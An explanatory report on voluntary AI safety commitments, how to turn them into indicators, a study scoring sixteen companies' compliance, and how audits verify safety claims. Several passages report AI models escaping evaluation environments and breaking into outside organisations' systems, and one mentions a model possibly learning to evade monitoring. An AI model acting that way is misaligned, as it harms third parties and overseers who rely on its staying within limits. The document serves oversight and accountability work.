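# Measuring voluntary AI safety commitments: common indicators and self-chosen ones

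## Voluntary AI safety commitments and how they are monitored

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise that no law requires, made by a company or a state, to develop, test or release AI systems safely. A company or state that has made such a promise is called a signatory. Most commitments concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Signatories typically promise to test a model for dangerous abilities, guard it against theft, and tell the public what it can and cannot do.

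Monitoring means checking whether signatories do what they promised. Under a law, a regulator normally does this and can demand documents and impose fines. For a voluntary promise, usually nobody has that job or those powers. Whether anyone can tell if a company kept its promise therefore depends on what the company publishes, what outsiders can discover, and whether the promise was precise enough to check.

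### The main commitments by companies

On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of that day's fact sheet, records their promise of "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". The fuller text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises. Companies will red-team their models (attack them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour before others do), share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model). They will also reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. Finally, they will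 study the harms AI may do to society and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. A scope clause narrows these commitments considerably: promises about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the same company. Those promises therefore do not cover a cheaper, weaker version of a company's flagship model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not provide for a monitoring body or a measure of success.

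The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, followed within months with a code of conduct dated 30 October 2023 (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers eleven actions as "voluntary guidance", and any organisation may endorse it, including universities and public bodies. Much of it overlaps with the White House text, including the risks to test for (weapons, hacking, self-copying, bias), but it adds actions on technical standards and on protecting personal data and intellectual property. It calls for testing at several checkpoints, "in particular before deployment". Unlike the White House, the G7 governments undertook to develop monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation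 of mostly rich countries. The resulting reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025 and drew first responses from 19 companies, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. Their central promise, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will assess and limit severe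 risks from its frontier models. In it, the company sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it will stay below them, and commits in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. The company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. It may also withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments limit this freedom by stating that "[i]t should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

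The newest of the four is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration now uses for AI in general, so the title does not restrict the Accord to some future machine. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

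1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack into technical systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes whatever problems turn up.
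3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work, receives the reports of the internal team and the outside auditor, and sees to it that the company fixes the problems.

Infosecurity Magazine links the clause on hacking to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of evaluation environments onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own testing incidents.

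The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to the National Law Review. It also has no rules on who counts as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test, or whether anyone outside the company can read the result. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Some of the steps are ones the companies already take or had promised before, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, so a signatory could satisfy part of the Accord without changing what it does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns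 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Some of the gaps may still close, because on 3 December officials and signatories agreed dates for putting the layers in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

States have signed declarations of their own, including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which had 28 signatories, and the New Delhi Declaration of 2026. MeriTalk reports that the New Delhi Declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures".

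At least one other scheme is reportedly unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether developers follow it. The Trump administration completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers in August 2026 but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

### Indicators and metrics, processes and outcomes

In 2023 the seven companies promised something close to "we test models before release". Nobody can judge whether a company has kept that promise without deciding what to look at. An indicator is a defined question or quantity that shows whether, or how far, an actor keeps a commitment. One indicator for this promise might be whether the company finished testing its newest model for help with biological weapons before the day it released the model to the public.

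A metric is an indicator in the form of a number, with a stated unit and procedure. "The percentage of models released this year that the company had tested before their release date" is a metric, provided that somebody also states which models count and what counts as a test. Without its counting rule, a percentage is close to worthless as evidence, because the same behavior can produce very different scores. For example, a company might release five models in a year, a new flagship and four smaller, weaker ones, and test only the flagship and one of the smaller models before release. If every release counts, its score is two of five, or 40%. If only the flagship counts, as under the scope clause in the White House text, its score is one of one, or 100%.

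Indicators also differ in whether they measure what an actor does (process indicators) or what results (outcome indicators). Process indicators for the testing promise include whether the actor ran a test, how many of its models it tested, and whether outsiders took part. An outcome indicator could be the number of times in the six months after release that users got a tested model to give the dangerous help the tests were supposed to catch. Both kinds can be a number or a yes-or-no question. For example, "Did any released model contribute to a serious incident?" is an outcome indicator but not a metric.

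A company could score 100% on its process metric and still see three serious failures after release because its tests were shallow. Process indicators are popular because a company controls its own conduct and can report on it at once, but they can't show that the conduct did any good. Outcome indicators are closer to what the public cares about but harder to interpret. Severe incidents are rare, so a year with none may reflect good safeguards, luck, or a company that didn't look very hard for them.

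Nearly everything in the four company commitments concerns processes: testing, publishing, appointing and auditing. The Accord's clause on models that hack is an exception, because a company can have every control in place and still fail to meet it. Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access could be used to build an outcome metric for that clause, although a company that searches its logs more carefully than its rivals will find more cases.

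### Four things that can be mandatory

A scheme can make joining, reporting, the indicator reported on, or the target mandatory and leave the rest voluntary. People often call a whole scheme voluntary or mandatory, which leaves out most of what matters for measurement.

Joining is voluntary in all four company commitments. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD, Amazon's founder and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting where the Accord was signed, but did not sign it (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 and 2024 commitments, so joining one scheme does not reliably predict joining the next.

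Not every scheme requires companies to publish anything. Signatories of the White House and Seoul commitments promised public documents. But under the Accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and the National Law Review observes that the public may have to rely on the companies' word that they passed.

A self-chosen indicator is one that the reporting company or state selects or defines, whereas a mandated indicator is one that someone else has fixed for all reporters. The target is the level that counts as success, and a scheme can fix an indicator without fixing a target. For example, a company required to report what share of its models it tested can answer 40%, whereas a requirement to test all models sets a target of 100%. Signatories to the Seoul commitments accept a strict target, agreeing not to deploy a model if they cannot keep its risk below a threshold,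 but they set that threshold themselves.

| Commitment | Joining | Reporting | Indicator | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary | Public report on each significant new model in scope | Topics fixed, measures left to the company | Red-team every major release in scope; no standard for how well |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Voluntary | Public reports recommended; separate reporting framework, also voluntary | Common questions in the framework | None |
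| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Public safety framework, with updates | Chosen by the company | Stay below thresholds that the company sets |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Voluntary | To the company's own board | Open; the companies are to develop standards | No numerical target; models should not hack |

The Hiroshima row combines voluntary participation with mandated indicators, the combination people most easily overlook. No company has to take part in the reporting framework, but every company that does answers the same questions. Indicators can therefore be mandated without a law, so an argument against legal compulsion is not by itself an argument against common indicators. Reporting could also be mandatory while the indicators are self-chosen, for example if a legislature required every frontier developer to publish an annual safety report but let each developer decide what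 to include.

### Who should choose the indicators

If joining stays voluntary, as it does in all four schemes, the main remaining question is whether each signatory picks its own indicators or someone sets them for all, and both options have drawbacks.

There is a strong case for mandated indicators wherever the purpose is to compare companies or identify those that lag behind. Suppose one company reports that its own staff tested every model it released, and another reports that outside experts spent 240 hours testing its flagship model. Both statements may be true and informative, but a reader cannot tell from them which company tests more thoroughly, and each company has presumably picked the figure that flatters it. If both had to report the share of this year's releases that outsiders tested before release, the answers might be 0% and 20%, which are directly comparable.

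The incidents behind the Accord show how a fixed indicator can miss a problem. The Claude models that accessed other organisations' systems did so from evaluation environments, while they were being tested. If a standard-setter in 2023 had chosen "share of models tested before release" as the common measure, every company involved could have scored 100% in 2026 despite the failure. A company free to choose its own indicators could have added one on the security of its test environments in the week it discovered the failure, but it could also have left that indicator out. The National Law Review describes the same difficulty in regulation generally, noting that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete as the technology changes. It finds a legitimate argument for setting minimum governance requirements and letting companies decide how to meet them.

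One compromise is to require a small common core of indicators and let each company add its own. Whether this would keep the advantages of both approaches depends on which indicators are in the core, and on whether a loose promise such as "we test models before release" can be turned into a question that different companies would interpret the same way.

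## Turning a promise into an indicator

Voluntary commitments often put several promises in one long sentence. Turning one into an indicator requires splitting the sentence into single claims, naming the actor and what it must act on, setting a date, deciding what counts as evidence, and choosing a scoring rule. The commitment rarely settles these points, so two careful people can score the same company differently. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is, by its own description, the first comprehensive attempt to do this for the 2023 White House commitments. It scores sixteen companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, eight more that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

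### Five steps from text to question

The promise to protect model weights, for example, contains three duties in the White House text: limiting access to the weights "to those whose job function requires it", running a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak them, and keeping them in a suitably secure environment. A company can do any one of these and neglect the others, so each needs its own question. Alternatives joined by "or" should stay in one question. Under the promise on outside reports of flaws, a company may set up bounties, contests or prizes, or it may add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws. Either one keeps the promise, so a company that did what it promised would lose marks if each had its own question.

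Naming the actor and the object is harder than it sounds, mostly because of the object. The weights promise covers only unreleased weights, and Meta lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so the promise covers those models only until release. The scope clause, which determines which models count, matters even more. Wang and colleagues point out that the July 2023 version set the bar at the industry's best models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and that the September version lowered it to the company's own best. A company that trailed the leaders might never have released a model in scope under the July wording, but each of its new flagships would normally count under the September wording.

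Neither version sets a deadline, and without one a company can't be judged late. Whoever writes the indicator therefore has to set a date by which the company should have acted, and another on which the search for evidence stops.

Somebody then has to decide what counts as evidence. The White House text lists a model's capacity to copy itself among the risks to consider in testing. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the signing, a Meta spokesperson said that the company did not specifically test for self-replication but did assess its models for autonomous hacking ability, which could be considered a precursor. Unless the indicator's definition specifies in advance whether a related test is enough, the scorer has to decide case by case.

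The scoring rule has to cover companies that have done only part of what they promised, companies with no product that the question applies to, and companies that have published nothing to show whether they kept the promise.

### Thirty indicators for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues took every indicator word for word from the commitments, to stay as close as possible to what the companies had signed. Each of the eight commitments produced between two and seven indicators, for a total of thirty. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents were enough to show that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The team made 480 of these decisions. It searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored press reports, leaks and outside analyses, partly for fairness, because companies could then control their own scores by deciding what to publish. It stopped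 collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, the team looked at the company's flagship on that date, such as o1 for OpenAI or Firefly Image 3 for Adobe.

Indicators quoted word for word from a promise are faithful to it but just as vague. One indicator is "protect children", which nobody could score as written. The team therefore wrote criteria for each indicator and refined them when scorers disagreed. The criterion for "protect children" mentions partnerships with organisations such as Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children to combat child sexual abuse material, and it excludes merely funding outside research. These choices are reasonable, but none of them is in the White House text. Most decisions about what counts are in the criteria, so the rubric is further from the companies' own words than the verbatim indicators suggest.

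Two of the authors scored all 480 pairs independently and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the rest until it settled on a score for each. Two people answering yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect, though the authors call it substantial. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments and to company documents that varied a lot in detail.

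OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The mean was 52% according to the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings and 53% in their preprint, while the first page of the conference paper has 54%. Averages for the individual commitments, from the preprint, varied far more than that:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Could a company keep it without telling the public? |
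|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | The tests, yes; but companies also promised to publish their procedures |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Yes |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 17% or 23% | Yes |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | Hardly, since outsiders have to know about the offer |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | Hardly, since users should be able to recognise the content |
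| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | No |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Mostly |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | Partly |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market incentives, since these reports also serve as advertising. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering trust and safety teams. OpenAI missed it because the researchers found a Safety and Security Committee in its documents but no mention of a trust and safety team, so what a company calls a group of staff can determine whether it gets a point.

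The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself could earn a company two of the thirty points, which explains a little of the gap. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than the September group, at 69% against 45%, although both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that signing changed anything.

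### What a zero means

The abstract gives an average score of 17% for model-weight security, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public document good enough to show compliance, so a company with excellent secret defences gets the same score as a company with none. The companies never promised to publish their security arrangements, and Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about them could help thieves. They also note that at least one company satisfied every indicator under this commitment, so the others could probably say more without weakening their security. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it isn't evidence that anyone broke the promise.

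The rubric scores what a company publishes, which can differ from what it does. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but got zero on all three red-teaming indicators because its documents did not show what risks the exercises covered or how structured they were. If the exercises did cover the right risks, Salesforce could have gained points by publishing those details, without running any more tests. Anthropic was the only company whose documents indicated an insider-risk programme. If it had closed the programme but left the document online, it would have kept its point.

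Still, the scores carry some information about conduct. A company can't honestly document a programme that it doesn't have, so a point is decent evidence that something exists, even if it shows little about how well it works. A zero is much weaker evidence that nothing exists, and how weak depends on the promise. For the seven public-reporting indicators, the companies promised to publish, so a zero comes close to showing a breach, provided that the flagship was in scope. According to the detailed scores, only five of the sixteen companies reported safety evaluations for severe risks, which is more worrying than the result on weights. Wang and colleagues treat public reporting as the only commitment that obliged companies to disclose anything. That slightly understates what the companies signed, because the White House text also has them "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures".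 The companies therefore owed the public at least some information on the matters covered by ten of the thirty indicators. For most of the other twenty, and above all for weight security, the study mainly records which companies have said something.

### How scoring choices move the numbers

The 17% also depends on how Palantir is scored. Palantir is not known to be a frontier model developer, and the preprint's detailed table gives it all three weight-security points by default. With those points, the average is 22.9%, the figure in the preprint's results section, and ten companies have zero. Counting Palantir as zero gives an average of 16.7% and eleven companies at zero, which matches the abstract. Leaving Palantir out, probably the most sensible option, gives 17.8%.

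The same default has a bigger effect on watermarking, the commitment with the highest average. Half of the sixteen companies make no models that produce sound or images, and they got full marks because they had nothing to label. The average is 92% for all sixteen companies and 84% for the eight that do make such models, which is still the best result in the study. The distortion can be severe for a single company. For example, seven of Palantir's fourteen points in the detailed table are for promises that did not apply to it. Such points also count toward a company's overall score, which is one of several problems with scores that combine many indicators.

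The rubric is stricter than the promise in two places. Wang and colleagues split the either-or promise on bug bounties into two indicators, so a company needs both for full marks. Eight companies satisfied at least one, so the commitment would score 50% instead of 34% if either were enough, as the White House wrote it. The second case concerns the dangers that red-teamers should look for, from biological weapons to self-copying. Companies promised to give these significant attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Wang and colleagues omit that condition from the passage they quote and require full coverage of the list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit. Adobe's flagship model generates images, so testing whether it can copy itself would make little sense, and a zero on this indicator doesn't show that Adobe fell short of what it signed.

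Two checks of the same programme can also give different results. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bug bounties because they found that it had expanded its programme to include model issues. But Transformer had reported that the programme excluded issues with OpenAI's models. The programme may have changed between the two checks, though the OpenAI page that Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2023, before the Transformer article. More likely, they and Transformer understood "model issues" differently. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who has assessed AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

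This doesn't undermine the study's main finding, that companies' public evidence is patchy and very uneven, but it does mean that a difference of a few points between two companies deserves little weight. The team released a justification and sources for each score, so others can redo the calculations under different rules.

### What the authors recommend

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from the exercise, all addressed to the people who write commitments.

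The team wants each commitment to state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show it has been met. The detail could go into an appendix so that the main text stays readable. The team's own difficulties show why this precision is needed. Meta, for instance, claimed to have kept the promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models. The team disagreed and gave points on those indicators only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure, but the wording of the White House text doesn't settle which reading is right.

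They also want commitments to fit the company, or at least its place in the supply chain. Asking a company that builds no models how it guards model weights makes little sense. They point to a set of 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse as a better example, where Meta and Microsoft had different duties because the two companies run different platforms. Tailoring means that fewer companies answer the same question, so it works best for questions that clearly don't apply to some of them.

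Finally, they recommend that the public be able to verify the results, for example through a report from each company six months after signing on what it did for each commitment. They would like these reports to show whether signing changed what companies did. This is much harder to establish than compliance, because a company that already ran a bug bounty in 2022 would earn its point in 2024 without having changed anything. Detecting this would require measuring the same indicator before the signing. Anthropic already has a web page that matches each of its commitments to its own actions, and they recommend the format to other companies without claiming that it proves compliance.

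### A worked example: the Accord's first deadlines

The White House Accord had no dates until the meeting of 3 December. CNA, quoting a White House statement, reports five milestones from that meeting. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They have committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. By the same date, they "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance with the Accord.

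The splitting is easy here and the dates come with the text. The actor needs a little care. The Accord speaks of every company that trains and deploys frontier models, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that far more companies deploy models than train them. The milestones concern only the six that signed. Even among those six there is a wrinkle, because xAI signed the Accord while CNA's list of companies at the December meeting has SpaceX instead, so an indicator about a board committee has to specify whose board. With that settled, each milestone yields a question:

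| Milestone | Indicator | What a "yes" leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, by 31 December 2026 | Had the company given named staff the job of checking its model controls by that date? | The team's size and powers; whether an existing team counts |
| External auditor, by 31 December 2026 | Had the company signed a contract with an outside auditor by that date? | Who counts as independent; what the auditor examines |
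| Process for internal controls, by 31 December 2026 | Had the company announced a process by that date? | What the process must contain |
| Minimum internal standards, by 31 January 2027 | Had the company adopted written standards by that date? | Everything the standards must require |
| Board committee, by 31 January 2027 | Had a committee of independent directors met to review compliance by that date? | What "aim" demands; what the review must cover |

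Someone with access to the company could answer all five questions with a yes or no. The announcement is the easiest to check, since outsiders should be able to find it. The internal team is nearly as easy, although Crowell & Moring observe that many AI developers already have internal safety teams.

The milestone on minimum standards is the vaguest of the five. The published wording doesn't specify the minimum or make clear whether the six companies will share one standard or each write their own. On a yes-or-no indicator, a company that adopted a single sentence requiring staff to "monitor models appropriately" would score the same as one that adopted fifty pages of tests and limits. The indicator can establish that a document exists by 31 January, but learning anything about safety from it would require specifying what the document should contain, for example how often the company checks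 its models' actions for unauthorised access and who can halt a training run when a check fails.

The board milestone has a different problem. The company promised only to aim for the committee to meet by 31 January, so it may still have kept its word if the committee doesn't meet by then. It is best to record whether the meeting took place by that date, without judging whether missing it amounts to a breach. Almost any company could pass an indicator based on effort, such as whether it had set a date for the meeting.

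Some of the content missing from the milestones is in the Accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause on auditors, which requires them to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The milestone, as CNA quotes it, drops the Accord's word "independent" and has the auditor monitor model safety, which is a looser task. An auditor who reads a company's safety reports once a quarter could be said to monitor model safety without testing any controls. An indicator based on the Accord's wording would be met only if the auditor had completed an assessment of the controls, so a signed contract would not be enough.

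The Accord requires companies to fix problems, which could be turned into a metric such as the share of problems raised by the auditor that the company fixed within 90 days. The text supports counting problems and fixes but gives no basis for the 90-day deadline, so whoever publishes the metric should label the deadline as their own choice. Otherwise, a company that takes 100 days will seem to have broken its commitment, even though it never promised to meet that deadline.

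As of early December, none of the deadlines has passed, so every company should be scored "not yet due" on every indicator. From 1 January, the rule that Wang and colleagues used would give a zero both to a company that had hired no auditor and to one that had hired an auditor without saying so publicly. Such silence is quite likely, because the announced process is the only part of this that the Accord requires companies to publish. It would be better to add a separate answer, "no public evidence", and keep "no" for cases where a company admits that it missed the date or somebody else shows that it did.

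## What makes an indicator verifiable

An indicator is verifiable if someone other than the reporter can confirm or refute the answer from evidence they can obtain. Even a precisely worded question can get an answer that nobody outside the company can check. A newspaper reader has only what the company publishes, whereas an auditor working in the company's offices may see its logs, so the same indicator can be verifiable for the auditor but not for the reader.

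### Five kinds of evidence

From weakest to strongest, the evidence for a safety claim can be:

1. The company's own statement. Its value depends on how much it gives others to check. In a survey answer that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, among the outside testers of its o3 model. Anyone can ask them whether they did the work. Had OpenAI credited only "leading experts", there would be nobody to ask.
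2. A published document, such as a system card, which is the report a company issues with a new model. Experts can search it for gaps and contradictions, but the company decides what goes in. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that system cards often leave out methods and sometimes don't name the outside testers.
3. A document that an external assessor has checked, usually against some unpublished material. METR did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.
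4. An outside measurement with access to the model. Here the assessor produces a result of its own. OpenAI described in November 2025 how outside teams apply their own methods to early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from before its release. An assessor doesn't always need the company's help. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025 without any company involvement.
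5. Continuing access inside the company, for months or longer, to such things as logs, unreleased models and staff. An assessor who stays can see what changes between one release and the next.

This order is only a rule of thumb. A detailed document that names its testers can be better evidence than a rushed measurement, and access to the model does not help verify claims about anything other than the model.

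### The order applied to three claims

The table gives what each kind of evidence can add for three claims that a company might make about itself.

| Evidence | "We red-teamed the model" | "Our model weights are secure" | "No agent reached an outside system" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own statement | Names of testers, if given | Almost nothing to check | A claim that any victim could refute |
| Published document | Methods, results and visible gaps | Policies, but not whether they work | Incidents that the company found and chose to disclose |
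| Checked document | Whether the tests took place as described | Whether the policies exist and staff know them | Whether the public account matches the incident files |
| Measurement of the model | Dangers that the company's tests missed | Nothing | Whether the model tries to break out when the assessor tests it |
| Continuing access | Whether bad results delayed a release | Weak points, and changes over time | Logs of real runs, including those before release |

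The red-teaming claim is the easiest to confirm but, on its own, the least informative, because an afternoon of half-hearted testing would make it true. An assessor can learn more by repeating a sample of the company's tests and checking whether the company published only the flattering results.

The claim about weights concerns the company's computers, buildings and staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public product well, with logins and monitoring for abuse, while leaving the machines that store the weights comparatively exposed. A thief who got the weights could run the model without the public product's safeguards. The most direct evidence comes from penetration testing, in which the company pays outsiders to try to break in, though a failed attempt shows only that one team did not get in with the time and tools it had.

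"No agent reached an outside system" is the hardest of the three to confirm, though a single log entry could refute it. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with software tools, often over many steps, and a large developer runs many of them. If one of 100,000 runs ended in a break-in, an assessor who read the logs of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have a 1% chance of finding it. Searching all the logs automatically would help if the logs are complete and the search can recognise a break-in.

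Some of the relevant logs may be held outside the company. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended limits of a test (OpenAI, 2026). A company that searched only its own records could therefore make the claim in good faith and be wrong.

Testing the finished model isn't enough either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers the inside access it recommends, but its point about timing still holds. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it might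 worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to evade monitoring, which a conventional test before release can't rule out.

A company can make all three claims easier to verify by narrowing them. For example, "our weights are secure" could become "an outside team tried to steal our weights in the past twelve months, and we have fixed every serious weakness it found". An assessor could check each part of that sentence.

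### What an assessor needs

Formal permission to see records is of little use if the assessor doesn't have time to read them. In the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

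Competent assessors are scarce, partly because one assessment may require expertise in AI evaluation, computer security, biology and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors will often have to hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole assessment. The shortage also makes independence harder, because many people who know frontier AI well hold shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

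An assessor's pay should not depend on the result, but this rule alone doesn't make the assessor independent. An assessor who hopes for a second contract has a reason to be lenient in the first, and so does an unpaid one who hopes for further access. Other professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a limit, because there are so few frontier companies to audit. They would prefer ways of paying auditors that don't involve the audited company, and wanted progress on this by the end of 2026.

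The assessor also has to state the scope, including what the audit left out and why. A favourable finding about a flagship product can be correct and still mislead readers about the company, which may have an internal model with broader permissions and weaker controls.

Finally, the assessor needs freedom to publish, especially when the findings are bad. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit. But without a time limit, the company could delay publication until people lost interest in the findings.

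### Two audits that satisfy the same clause

Desai (2026) points out in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* that two developers could satisfy the White House Accord's clause on outside auditors with assessments of vastly different rigour. The article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

Company A hires a firm for three weeks to check one control, a filter meant to stop its public chatbot from answering questions about chemical weapons. The firm sends the chatbot several thousand questions and reports that the filter works. Company B lets an outside team in for eight months. The team reads logs from training runs, interviews staff and stages fake incidents to see whether the company's monitors detect them, and it reports eleven problems.

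Both companies have worked with an outside auditor, so both would score "yes" on a yes-or-no indicator. A strict reader could object that A's auditor looked at only one control when the clause covers all of them, but nobody has the authority to settle the dispute. Counting the problems found would be worse, because A would then appear to be the safer company. The National Law Review rightly notes that an auditor chosen by the company can still do a meaningful review. Whether the review is meaningful depends on the safeguards for the auditor's independence and on the scope of the audit, and the Accord leaves both to the company.

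### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a serious fault, and an audit finds 60% of such faults and never reports one that isn't there. The audit will find the fault at 12 companies and miss it at eight. The 80 sound companies also get clean reports, so eight of the 88 clean reports are wrong. A clean report is therefore useful evidence, but it only roughly halves the chance that a company has a serious fault, from 20% to about 9% (8/88).

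If a share *f* of companies has a fault and an audit finds a share *d* of faults, the chance of a fault after a clean report is *f*(1 − *d*) / [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)]. With *f* still at 20%, an audit as narrow as company A's might find only 20% of faults, and its clean report would lower the risk to about 17%. A clean report from an audit that found 90% of faults would lower the risk to about 2%, but the two reports could have the same wording.

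A second audit with the same 60% detection rate would lower the original 9% to about 4%, but only if it were equally likely to catch a fault that the first one had missed. Two auditors who both look only at the public chatbot will tend to miss the same faults. If the company can keep a fault it knows about out of the audit's scope, the detection rate for that fault is zero, and a clean report is no evidence that the fault is absent.

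All of these percentages are assumptions. Real detection rates are hard to measure because a fault that every auditor misses goes unnoticed until it causes trouble. Planting known faults and counting how many the auditors find would give a rough estimate.

### Proposed levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how much confidence it supports, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations that would do the audits. Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

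| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, in several versions, with a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Internal safety documents, records of decisions, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
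| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
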